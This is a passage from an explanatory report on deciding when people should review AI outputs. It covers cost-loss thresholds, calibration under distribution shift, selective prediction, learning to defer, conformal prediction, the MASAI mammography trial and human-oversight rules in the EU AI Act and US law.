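Medicine uses a closely equivalent calculation to decide when to intervene. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* gives an example that assigns a harm of 95 to an undetected disease, 15 to a treated one and 5 to an unnecessary intervention. Intervening is worthwhile when the risk of disease is above 5/85, or 5.9%.

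Doctors can also order a test before deciding. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* recommends testing only when the probability of disease lies between two thresholds. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for the lower threshold that is the break-even formula for review with c set to zero. The test's sensitivity replaces the catch rate, and its false-positive rate replaces the wrongful override rate. De Rooij and colleagues add that an expensive or harmful test may not be worthwhile even between the thresholds, for the same reason that the review rule includes c.

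Their survey of tuberculosis studies also shows how hard it is to agree on the losses. Calculations based on the harms of the disease and its treatment put the treatment threshold at about 2% to 3%, but most doctors said they wouldn't treat below 20% to 50%. One explanation is that doctors feel worse about harming a patient by unnecessary treatment than about failing to treat a sick one. In a study in Rwanda, the calculated threshold rose from 2.8% to 11.9% once it included cost and regret. Reviewers may likewise act on values of M and W that differ from those their managers wrote down.

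### A fixed threshold after calibration is lost

The cost-loss rule works only if the stated probability is accurate. In the earlier example of a prevalence shift, the true chance that an alarm was right fell from 47% to 14%. If treatment costs 20 units and prevents a loss of 100, the threshold is 20%. Staff should then treat patients with an alarm before the shift, but not after it unless they have other evidence of illness.

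If the display still shows 47%, staff will treat all 1,140 patients with an alarm, at a cost of 22,800 units a month. Leaving them untreated would cost 16,000, since 160 of them are ill. The 20% threshold is still correct, but staff are comparing it with the wrong number. In an outbreak, the displayed risk would be too low, and staff could leave patients untreated whose real risk was well above the threshold.

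Standard measures of a forecast's value can miss losses caused by miscalibrated probabilities. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), which evaluates short-range forecasts of heavy rain, calculates the savings from acting at every available probability threshold and reports the best result for each cost-loss ratio. If the probabilities were miscalibrated, a user who acted whenever the forecast probability reached their cost-loss ratio could do worse than the reported result. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) proposes also checking whether the costs a user would expect from the forecast match the costs incurred.

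Miscalibration also leads a service to review too much or too little if it uses the model's own confidence to estimate p. Yu and colleagues tested a deliberately overconfident version of their river model. When they used its confidence to choose which days to review, the cost was 1.478 units a day, compared with 0.566 when they estimated the risk of error from past cases with known outcomes.

The river study also suggests checking the action threshold before hiring reviewers. With a warning threshold of 50%, the original model cost about 2.6 units a day. An automatic threshold based on the costs reduced this to 0.596 without any review. The best review policy cost 0.416, but its simulated reviewers never made a mistake.

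### What the sum leaves out

An expected-loss calculation lets many small savings offset one catastrophe. If no saving can make up for a death, an organisation may prefer to limit how often deaths happen. The paper on financial documents proposes a separate maximum rate for each critical kind of error, so that good performance elsewhere can't make up for exceeding it. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) takes a related approach, choosing the cheapest form of oversight that meets a reliability target, with an optional limit on the most severe losses. Someone still has to choose the limits, and perhaps no available form of review can meet them.

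The loss from one error may also depend on how many others there are. From October 2027, US states whose food-aid payment error rate is 6% or more will have to pay part of the benefit costs. Correcting a few more errors could save a state at 6.1% a great deal of money, but would bring no such saving to a state at 4%.

Review also delays the decision, which can harm the person waiting. For a patient with sepsis, that harm could outweigh the reviewer's time many times over. If counting the delay raised the cost of each review from 1 unit to 3, the invented service would need an error rate of 9.5% to break even. Waiting times also rise steeply as reviewers approach full capacity. In the simplest textbook model of a queue with one reviewer, a six-minute review is finished on average 30 minutes after the case arrives if the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, and two hours after if the reviewer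 is busy 95% of the time.

Staff hours are limited, too. At six minutes each, 10,000 reviews take 1,000 hours a month. A service with half that time must halve either the number of reviews or the time spent on each. Hurrying is likely to lower the catch rate. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists time pressure, high caseloads and interruptions among the factors that make missed findings more likely in radiology. More thorough reviews might be a better use of staff time. If each review took five times as long and the catch rate stayed the same, the gain of 35,600 units after the shift would become a loss of 4,400. If the catch rate also rose to 80%, the result would be a gain of 19,600.

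*The Checking Problem (2026)* argues that tools can be worth using even with full review if checking takes much less work than producing the output, as when software copies fields from a document. Full review removes that benefit when checking takes nearly as much work as making the decision.

An average error rate can also hide unequal treatment. A rate of 4% might consist of 3% for 9,000 patients and 13% for the other 1,000. Review would then save money for the smaller group, even though it loses money overall. Even with separate calculations for each group, adding the results would give only the total loss, not who bears it. Reviewers may also catch fewer errors in one group than in another.

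The terms "catch" and "wrongful override" also simplify what reviewers do. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, point out that clinicians may follow only part of a recommendation, and that even a wrong AI diagnosis might lead them to order a useful test or an early follow-up. The sum omits these benefits, as well as the harm if the extra test turns out to be unnecessary.

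### When the error rate is uncertain

A service rarely knows p exactly. If an audit of 200 outputs finds eight errors, the estimate is 4%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.7% to 7.7% and includes the break-even rate of 6.3%. An audit of 500 outputs with 20 errors narrows the interval to about 2.5% to 6.1%, which is just low enough to conclude that review isn't justified. Confirming a very low error rate takes a much larger sample. The financial-documents paper calculates that about 2,995 independent cases without a single error are needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 0.1%.

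Lijo (2026) argues in *Counting the Bandages* that it is better to check too much than too little. In Lijo's model, a person who needs five minutes on average to find an error loses 33.5 minutes per task by believing that an AI system is ten times more reliable than it is, but only seven minutes by believing that it is ten times less reliable. However, the model assumes that checking never spoils correct work, so it may underestimate the loss from unnecessary checking.

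Uncertainty about the model is a good reason to review more only if the reviewers would still be reliable when the model was failing. In the invented service, if error rates of 4% and 12% are equally likely and the catch rate is 60% at both, reviewing everything gains an average of 10,400 units a month. If the catch rate would be only 30% at the higher error rate, reviewing everything loses an average of 7,600 units a month.

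Yu and colleagues' results also depend on simulated reviewers who make no mistakes. When they applied their river model to ten other stations, it was wrong on 34% to 83% of days. Reviewing every day had the lowest cost at eight of the stations, at one unit a day. Their formula implies that this policy could cost up to 11 units a day if reviewers were right 90% of the time.

### The case for reviewing everything

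Some people would say this calculation is the wrong basis for deciding how much to review. A person who may lose a child or be refused treatment has a claim to be heard by someone who can understand the circumstances and answer for the result, however accurate the model is. Reviewing every case also treats everyone alike, whereas any rule for skipping cases could leave one group with less protection than another. It also gives some protection against irreversible errors of a kind that nobody has yet measured. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) similarly presents oversight as a way to promote fairness, maintain trust and help organisations comply with regulations, as well as to correct errors.

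These are serious reasons, but a weak review doesn't satisfy them. A reviewer who has six minutes and habitually agrees with the model hasn't really heard anyone's case. Equal access to review doesn't protect people equally if reviewers miss more errors in some groups. A review that catches 30% of errors is also a weak safeguard against irreversible harm, since 840 of the 1,200 errors in the invented service would still get through.

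Universal review can also harm patients by introducing more errors than it corrects. At the original error rate, 400 patients a month would receive a wrong result without review. With universal review, 448 would, because reviewers would leave 160 of the original errors uncorrected and add 288 new ones.

Of the 14,800 units that universal review loses each month, 10,000 pay for reviewers' time and 4,800 are the harm from 48 additional mistakes. Someone who believes that every patient is owed a human decision could accept the financial loss to respect that right, but the additional mistakes harm patients themselves. An organisation that wants universal review on principle therefore has a particular duty to give reviewers enough time and information to make a real decision, and to measure whether they do.

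## Choosing which cases a person reviews

When reviewing every output is not worthwhile, a service can still benefit from reviewing the outputs most likely to be wrong. It has to choose them before anyone knows the right answers, so it uses past data to estimate where the model fails. A distribution shift can therefore make both the model and the selection of cases less reliable.

### Reviewing one case in ten

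In the invented hospital service, the model is wrong 4% of the time, and reviewing all 10,000 outputs loses 14,800 units a month. Suppose reviewers see only the 1,000 outputs about which the model is least confident, and that these contain 200 of the 400 errors. With the same catch rate of 60%, they correct 120 errors and save 12,000 units. They also make 24 correct outputs wrong. Subtracting 2,400 units for those mistakes and 1,000 for the reviewers' time leaves a net gain of 8,600 units a month.

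The gain comes entirely from the selection. A random 1,000 outputs would contain about 40 errors, and reviewing them would lose 1,480 units.

Now suppose a shift raises the number of errors to 1,200, of which only 240 fall in the flagged group.

| Each month | Flagged, before | Unflagged, before | Flagged, after | Unflagged, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 1,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 |
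| Wrong outputs | 200 | 200 | 240 | 960 |
| Error rate | 20% | 2.2% | 24% | 10.7% |
| Net gain from reviewing them | 8,600 | −23,400 | 11,120 | 24,480 |

Reviewers would notice only that they were correcting 144 errors a month instead of 120, which would make their work look slightly more worthwhile. But unless someone checked some of the unflagged cases, no one would see that their error rate is now 10.7%, well above the break-even rate of 6.3%, and that they need review too.

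If the shift also halved the catch rate to 30%, reviewing the unflagged cases would lose 4,320 units, while reviewing the flagged ones would still gain 3,920. The service would then need another way to deal with the 960 errors that nobody sees.

These calculations assume reviewers do as well on doubtful cases as on the rest, which is probably optimistic. If they wrongly changed 10% of the correct outputs in the flagged group instead of 3%, the gain before the shift would fall from 8,600 units to 3,000. A service should measure both rates within the group it reviews.

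### A confidence cut-off

The simplest way to choose is to compare the model's confidence in its answer with a threshold, τ. If the confidence is at least τ, the answer stands. Otherwise the model abstains and a person decides. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026) traces this idea, now usually called selective prediction, to work Chow published in 1957.

Chow's rule applies the cost-loss rule to abstention. If an abstention costs C and an error costs M, the model should abstain whenever the chance of an error exceeds C/M. Reviewers in the invented service are imperfect, so its break-even rate of 6.3% replaces C/M. A person should review every output with confidence below 93.7%.

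This works if the model's confidence is calibrated and the reviewers are equally good at every kind of case. A service that always reviews its 1,000 least confident outputs doesn't need calibrated confidence, because only the order of the outputs matters. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), a work on selective prediction, warns that after a shift in the data a model may abstain too often or may answer cases unlike any in its training data. With a fixed threshold, too many abstentions would overwhelm the reviewers. A fixed quota would keep their workload steady but leave more errors unreviewed.

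Developers can choose a threshold with a statistical guarantee. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a paper on image classification, describes an algorithm by Geifman and El-Yaniv that uses labelled past cases to put an upper limit on the error rate among accepted answers. For example, if 500 past cases lie above a proposed threshold and the model got five of them wrong, the observed error rate is 1%, and developers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 2.1%. The limit applies to future cases only if they come from the same distribution as the past ones.

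Researchers often report the error rate among accepted cases at each level of coverage, which is the share of cases the model answers itself. Before the shift, the invented service has 90% coverage and an error rate of 2.2% among accepted cases. Outcomes for the other 10% depend on the reviewers. In *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026), deferred images go to a separate pathway for radiologists and don't count as correctly classified. This is sensible, since counting them as correct would assume that radiologists never make mistakes.

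A confidence cut-off can be a poor way to choose cases after a shift. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models for satellite imagery and measured how much accuracy improved when each model abstained on its least confident 10% of cases, the same share that the invented service reviews. The improvement shrank to zero as the shift became more severe, and for the most overconfident models it turned negative. Those models were right more often on the cases they set aside than on the ones they kept, so reviewers would have found more errors by choosing cases at random.

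The ranking failed because the models made confident errors on inputs that had drifted far. These errors made up an average of 9.9% of test samples across 15 of the models. The share was 14% for models pretrained on satellite data and 6% for those pretrained on ordinary photographs, so pretraining on the right kind of image did not protect against them. The researchers imposed these shifts themselves, and the ranking might still be useful under a milder one. But the model's confidence did not indicate that the ranking had failed.

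### Learned deferral

A confidence cut-off also doesn't account for how the reviewer's accuracy varies between cases. Suppose the model's confidence is 70% for each of two patients, and the reviewer would correctly judge 90% of patients like the first but only 60% of patients like the second. Both patients fall on the same side of the cut-off, though a referral would help only the first.

Learned deferral, usually called learning to defer, estimates the reviewer's accuracy as well as the model's. *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration* (Pearson, 2024) describes a version in which one set of functions estimates the probability of each answer and another estimates each reviewer's chance of deciding the case correctly. In the simplest form, each case goes to the model or reviewer most likely to get it right. Pearson also limits how many cases each person can take in a batch, and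 the system then looks for the assignment with the most expected correct decisions overall. A reviewer who is better than the model on every case will therefore get the cases where the difference is greatest.

The method needs a record of past human decisions and the correct answers. Many versions need every expert to decide every training case, which Pearson notes is often too expensive.

After a shift, both estimates may be wrong because the system has little evidence about how the model or the reviewers perform on new kinds of patients. Pearson's remedy is to measure how familiar each case is and, for unfamiliar ones, to move the estimate of a reviewer's accuracy towards that person's past average. This is safer than trusting an estimate that isn't based on any data, but it assumes that people do about as well on unfamiliar cases as on familiar ones. The crowdworkers in Liu and colleagues'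 experiments did worse on unfamiliar defendants and better on unfamiliar biographies, so a reviewer's past average could be too high or too low for unfamiliar cases.

Reviewers' accuracy can also change while the data stay the same, because they tire or learn. Mou and Wynn (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, give the deferral rule a recent history of each expert's results so that it can predict changes in that expert's accuracy. They report better decisions than earlier methods on image classification, medical diagnosis and hate speech. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) describes a rule that updates as cases arrive. In one simulation, two experts gradually swap specialities, and the share of cases each receives changes with their skills.

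Such methods need prompt and accurate feedback about which judgments were right. A child-protection agency, for example, doesn't have this. Once a system that learns from its own referrals stops sending a reviewer some kind of case, it gets no further evidence about whether that reviewer has improved at handling it.

### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction replaces the model's single answer with a set of answers that should contain the right one at a chosen rate. A person then decides the cases in which the set contains more than one answer.

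The invented service could choose the cut-off using 999 past patients whose outcomes it knows and whose records were not used to train the model. Each patient's score is one minus the probability that the model assigned to the true answer, so a higher score means a worse prediction. If the model gave a patient a 90% chance of illness and the patient proved to be ill, the score is 0.1.

The service then picks α, the share of future cases in which it will accept a set that omits the right answer. With n past patients, the scores are ordered from lowest to highest, and the cut-off is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up if necessary. If α is 2%, the cut-off here is the score in position 980.

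If the 980th score is 0.7, the set for a new patient includes every answer that the model gives a probability of at least 30%. A patient with a 10% chance of illness gets the set {well}. A patient with a 45% chance gets {ill, well}, and the service sends the case to a reviewer.

In the invented service, the 1,000 flagged cases could be exactly those whose sets contain both answers. The other 9,000 patients each have a set with one answer, which is wrong for 200 of them. That is 2% of all 10,000 patients, which is the agreed limit, α. After the shift, 960 sets, or 9.6%, leave out the right answer, nearly five times the limit.

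The guarantee fails because it requires exchangeable data, meaning that every ordering of the past patients and the new one is equally likely. If this holds, and ignoring ties, the new patient's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks, so it has a 98% chance of being among the lowest 980. This is true even if the model is inaccurate, though a poor model produces more sets with two answers. But if new patients are harder to classify than the old ones, their scores will tend to take the high ranks and more than 2% will exceed the cut-off.

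Even with exchangeable data, the guarantee covers only the average over all patients. The sets might miss the right answer for 1% of patients under 65 and 5% of older ones. The average miss rate would then be 2% if a quarter of patients are older and 4% if three quarters are.

Reweighting can correct for this kind of covariate shift. The service gives each past patient a weight equal to the frequency of such patients now divided by their frequency before. In this example, the weight is 3 for each older patient and 1/3 for each younger one. The new patient also gets a weight, and the service places that patient's unknown score at the top of the list as a precaution. The cut-off is the score at which the running total of the weights reaches 98% of their sum.

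Reweighting makes estimates less precise. With these weights, 1,000 past patients provide about as much information as 430 equally weighted ones. In practice, the service must also estimate the weights. Reweighting cannot help with a kind of patient who never appeared in the past data. It also assumes that the relation between inputs and outcomes is unchanged, so it doesn't correct for a concept shift. For a pure prevalence shift, the weights would depend on the outcome instead of on the patient's characteristics.

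Another repair, adaptive conformal inference, updates α after each outcome and makes no assumption about the kind of shift:

new α = current α + γ × (target α − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the last set lacked the right answer and 0 otherwise, and γ controls the size of the adjustment. With a target of 2% and γ at 0.01, one miss lowers the current α by 0.98 percentage points, which makes later sets larger. Each success raises it by 0.02 points, so 49 successes offset one miss. These adjustments force the long-run miss rate towards 2%, however the data change. After 10,000 cases with these settings, the average miss rate must be within about one percentage point of the target.

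The method meets its guarantee by giving reviewers more work. If misses continue, α falls to zero or below, and every set then contains every possible answer. Misses can also come in bursts that the long-run average hides. The larger problem is that the update needs the true outcome of every case, including those that nobody reviewed. If the service treats a reviewer's decision as the truth, the reviewer's mistakes will enter the calculation.

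Neither repair ensures that the reviewer decides correctly. A set containing both possible answers always includes the true one, but the reviewer still has to choose between them.

### Out-of-distribution flags

A model can be highly confident about a case unlike anything in its training data. An out-of-distribution flag is therefore based only on how unusual the inputs are. In *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*, Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023) send such cases directly to people. They argue that algorithms often fail on unfamiliar cases, and that a system for routing cases cannot easily learn this from past data that contain so few of them. They suggest that people can reason about a new situation.

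Pearson builds a flag of this kind from conformal prediction. A separate model estimates, for each possible class, how densely the training data cover cases like the new one. The method uses past cases to set a minimum density for each class. A new case that falls below the minimum for every class gets an empty prediction set and goes straight to a person, while the learned deferral rule assigns the rest. Pearson tested the method on synthetic bank fraud data and reports that it outperformed the usual form of learned deferral, particularly when conditions changed.

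It also matters to the reviewer whether a case is doubtful because it is new or because the evidence points both ways. Someone with wider experience may be able to settle a new case, but when the evidence is inconclusive, another test may be more useful than a second opinion.

Flagging unusual inputs for review makes sense if they carry a high risk of error, but they don't always. Images from a new scanner may differ from earlier images without being harder to classify, and a flag would then send all of them for review. Flagging can also miss a concept shift or a prevalence shift, because each case may still resemble earlier ones.

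In *PAIRAUDIT*, Tao and Jiang (2026) compared several ways to choose which records people review. They trained intrusion detectors without one type of attack, then included that type in the test data. With each method, reviewers could check 10% of the records. The table shows how many errors they would correct by starting with the least confident outputs, and how that number changes with other methods.

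| Missing attack type | Fuzzers | DoS Hulk | RDOS | XSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records reviewed | 2,531 | 2,712 | 1,419 | 1,141 |
| Errors corrected, least confident first | 225 | 1,098 | 440 | 383 |
| Change with Energy | −37 | −270 | −13 | +26 |
| Change with GNNSafe | −61 | −547 | −99 | −13 |
| Change with GRASP | −11 | +224 | −156 | −138 |
| Change with Trust Score | −24 | +887 | −41 | +167 |
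| Change with PairAudit | +103 | +790 | +340 | +80 |

Energy is a standard out-of-distribution score, and GNNSafe and GRASP spread such scores between connected records. All three did worse than simple confidence on at least three of the four tasks. Trust Score, which measures how close a record is to known examples of the predicted class, did very well on two tasks and slightly worse than confidence on the other two. A service therefore can't assume that a flag designed to find unusual cases will find more errors than confidence does.

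Tao and Jiang's own method, PairAudit, tests a new queue before adopting it. It looks for records whose predictions form an unusual pattern with those of connected records, and proposes using them to replace up to a third of the original queue. Reviewers first check random pairs, each with one proposed addition and one record that would be removed. PairAudit makes the rest of the exchange if its statistical model gives at least a 95% chance that doing so will correct more errors. On the four tasks, making this decision used 5% to 7% of the review budget.

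The trial stage was most useful when the proposed queue was worse than the original. On a separate dataset, the original queue would have corrected 1,120 errors and the proposed queue 863. PairAudit rejected the proposed queue after 66 of 1,282 checks and corrected 1,097 errors in total. A hospital could compare two queues in a similar way, although it would have to wait for reliable answers.

The results probably overstate how well PairAudit works. Tao and Jiang chose the tasks retrospectively, assumed that reviewers never make mistakes, and gave a missed attack the same value as a false alarm. PairAudit also gave priority to records that the detector had called harmless, which is where a missed attack of a new type would be. A service that did not know which kind of error to expect would lose this advantage. On the two tasks where they compared PairAudit with a queue that had the same priority,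 PairAudit still found more errors.

### One reader or two in breast screening

The strongest evidence that selection can work in practice comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) in south-west Sweden. European breast-screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every mammogram, and an AI score determined which ones also needed a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to ordinary double reading (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

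The AI system scored each examination from 1 to 10, with cut-offs that put about a tenth of examinations at each level. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The readers could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the system could also mark suspicious areas, which readers were supposed to reveal only after their own first look. They were also told to recall women in the highest 1% of risk unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

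| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers appearing between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI support, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, and false alarms hardly changed. In the final results, Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. Interval cancers are those found after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

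Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents this as 12% fewer interval cancers. The trial doesn't establish a reduction, because the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial was designed to show that the new arrangement was no more than 20% worse, and it did so by a small margin.

AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Some of the other 65 might have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused illness. Hernström and colleagues found that most of the additional cancers were invasive and that low-grade tumours confined to the milk ducts did not increase, which is reassuring. But as *Augmentation or erosion?* notes, the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, so the effect of AI-supported reading on either is unknown.

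The trial also gave radiologists the scores and marks while changing how second readings were allocated, so no one can tell how much of the improvement came from choosing the right cases. Because at least one radiologist still read every mammogram, the results provide little evidence about leaving low-scoring cases to the model alone.

MASAI also did not test a shift in the input data. All the mammograms came from one manufacturer's machines, and most of the 16 radiologists read more than 5,000 examinations a year. A new machine could change how many women score 10, or could move cancers into the groups that only one radiologist reads. One useful safeguard in the trial was that the 342 examinations the AI system failed to process because of a software fault went to standard double reading.

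### When the model withholds its answer

Most methods for choosing cases assume that when a model abstains, people decide as they would without a model. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, tested this assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states. Each clinician assessed nine real patients with acute respiratory failure and judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) were contributing to it. A patient could have any combination of the three.

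The researchers picked 28 of the model's 135 predictions by hand as unreliable, and only 10% of these were right. The clinicians judged the first three patients without AI. For the other six, one randomly chosen group saw all the model's predictions, while the other group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the unreliable ones. The table shows how clinicians judged the conditions that the unreliable predictions covered.

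| | No AI | Unreliable prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses that were correct | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Absent conditions diagnosed as present | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Present conditions missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Treatment decisions that were correct | 64% | 53% | 58% |

Showing clinicians the bad predictions had mostly led them to do too much. Withholding those predictions restored most of the lost diagnostic accuracy, mainly by removing false diagnoses. But clinicians missed more conditions than they had without AI, with the rate rising from 39% to 46%. This relative increase of about 18% could be due to chance, but the 35% rise in missed treatments was statistically significant.

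Some clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had to correctly answer a question about what deferral meant before continuing. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that the predictions still shown may also have drawn attention to the other conditions. Clinicians rated cases as slightly harder when the model deferred, so the deferral message may have changed how they approached the decision.

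The clinicians always assessed the patients without AI first, so practice or tiredness might explain part of the difference between their results with and without AI. The comparison between showing and withholding predictions does not have this problem, because the researchers assigned those groups at random. The clinicians were also answering an online survey, not treating real patients. The experiment favored selective prediction in one respect, because the researchers already knew which predictions were wrong. A real system would withhold some correct predictions and show some incorrect ones made with high confidence, especially after the input data change.

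The trade may be a bad one for a hospital if a missed treatment does much more harm than an unnecessary one. The results also create a problem for learned deferral, which may estimate reviewers' accuracy from decisions they made without a model. Those estimates could be too high for the patients whose illness is easiest to miss. A service should instead estimate accuracy from cases where reviewers knew the model had abstained, and count missed and false diagnoses separately.

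## Equipping reviewers and meeting legal duties

In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians tended to miss more illness when a short message told them that the model had deferred. A service therefore has to consider how it presents cases to reviewers as well as which cases it sends. Recent laws give a good deal of detail on who should review and what powers that person should have, but much less on how well the review must perform.

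### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act sets review duties for systems it classes as high-risk. It divides these duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists education, public administration, hiring, credit scoring and medicine among the areas where high-risk systems operate.

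Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design a system so that people can oversee it effectively while using it. Those people must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies and interpret its output. Under the European Commission's *Article 14* text, they must also be able to disregard, override or reverse any output, halt the system with a stop button or something similar, and "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias.

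The European Commission's *Article 26* text requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers who control the input data must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use.

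Of the duties in the two articles, the one on input data comes closest to a rule on covariate shift. A concept shift could leave the inputs representative, so only the monitoring duty would cover it. The six-month minimum for keeping logs may also be too short. An agency that waits two years for outcomes, as Allegheny does, would need to keep its logs at least that long to check whether the model was right. The Act does require deployers to keep logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose. However, a deployer that kept only the automatic logs might still have no record of what the reviewer decided.

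Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as searching for a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Police, migration, border and asylum authorities are exempt where the rule is disproportionate under EU or national law. This exemption could cover many of the likely users.

Requiring two confirmations can raise both the catch rate and the wrongful override rate. Suppose each person rejects 60% of false matches and 3% of true ones. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm a false match only 16% of the time, so the catch rate rises to 84%, but they will also reject 5.9% of true matches. This is a reasonable trade if arresting the wrong person is much worse than missing the right one. The benefit shrinks if the same blurred photograph misleads both people, and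 it disappears if the second person just agrees with the first.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards that providers need were late.

| High-risk system | Articles 14 and 26 apply from |
|---|---|
| Used in an area listed in Annex III, including remote biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
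| A product, or a safety component of one, under the product laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Already in use before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Already in use and intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A shift in the data is presumably not a change in the system's design, so an older system at a private company could become much less accurate without either article ever applying to it.

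The same regulation relaxed organisations' general duty to ensure that their staff are AI-literate. They must now take measures to support the development of that literacy. Article 26 separately requires deployers to choose trained reviewers.

Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that the provision on automation bias will achieve much. It places the duty on the provider, although the causes of this bias include people's motivation and how the deployer organises their work. It would also be hard to enforce, since proving that bias affected a decision requires knowing what an unbiased reviewer would have decided. They recommend that the technical standards refer to current research on how people work with AI.

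### Clinicians and insurers in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Federal law exempts software that advises clinicians if it meets four criteria. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it. The FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets the criteria.

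To satisfy this criterion, the FDA recommends a plain-language description of the patients the software is meant for, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. Clinicians can then judge whether the data represent their own patients. The output should also flag missing, corrupted or unexpected values for the individual patient. This could help reviewers catch faulty inputs, but the check might miss a fault that turns missing records into zeros, as happened in Allegheny.

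Software for urgent decisions fails the criterion because the FDA thinks clinicians are unlikely to have time for an independent review. For example, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules for certain software that predicts a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events, but it would if the same software predicted an event in the next 24 hours. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still hasn't said exactly when a decision counts as time-critical.

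The FDA's position exempts some software from the agency's supervision when clinicians have a real opportunity to review it, and keeps the rest under supervision. It does not require clinicians to carry out a review.

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, covers health insurers that use AI or other software to judge whether care is medically necessary. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, not the software, may deny, delay or modify care on those grounds. That person must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances.

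The Californian law does not set a minimum time for this. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of more than 300,000 payment denials prepared by a computer program. Cigna disputed the account. A regulator can easily check that a doctor signed each denial, but would need much more information to check that the doctor considered the patient's circumstances.

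### Information about the model and the case

Both the EU and the FDA expect reviewers to know a model's limits. An average accuracy figure conveys those limits poorly, and the figure given to participants in the heart-sound study may have made them doubt themselves. A list of the kinds of patients missing from the training data and the facts the model ignores could be more useful to a reviewer.

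Information about the case may matter more than information about the model. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found that contextual information the AI lacked, such as the patient's clinical history, improved professional radiologists' performance on average in an experiment, but AI predictions did not. This fits the Allegheny results, where screeners could use the caller's account and the full family history.

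Even a well-informed reviewer has to recognise when one of the model's limits is relevant. In *Warnings and Endorsements*, DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can do this when they may adjust an algorithm's prediction of a quantity. An algorithm is likely to be less accurate on inputs unlike its training data, so people should adjust those predictions more. The researchers expected participants to make adjustments that were too similar for familiar and unfamiliar inputs, which they call naïve adjusting.

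For example, suppose a model's predictions are 2 units too low for familiar cases and 20 too low for unfamiliar ones, and both kinds of case are equally common. If a reviewer adds 11 to every prediction, the average error will be zero, but every prediction will still be off by 9 units, which is worse than before for the familiar cases.

In the first of three online experiments, some participants saw both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, while others saw only one kind. The predictions of those who saw both were 143% to 176% further from the best possible prediction. These participants did not distinguish enough between the two kinds.

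The second experiment added warnings when input values were outside the range of the training data and endorsements when the values were typical. Warnings reduced participants' average deviation from the best prediction by 35%, endorsements by 28%, and the two together by 49%. The combined effect is close to the 53% that would result if each message removed its usual share of the error the other left. In the third experiment, the messages also helped with inputs only slightly outside the training range.

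These are large improvements for a simple measure, but they don't solve the whole problem. If the percentages from the first two experiments can be combined, participants who saw a mixture of inputs and both messages would still be 24% to 41% further from the best prediction than people who saw only one kind of input. Reviewers could therefore find the middle of a gradual shift, when familiar and unfamiliar cases arrive together, harder than the beginning or the end.

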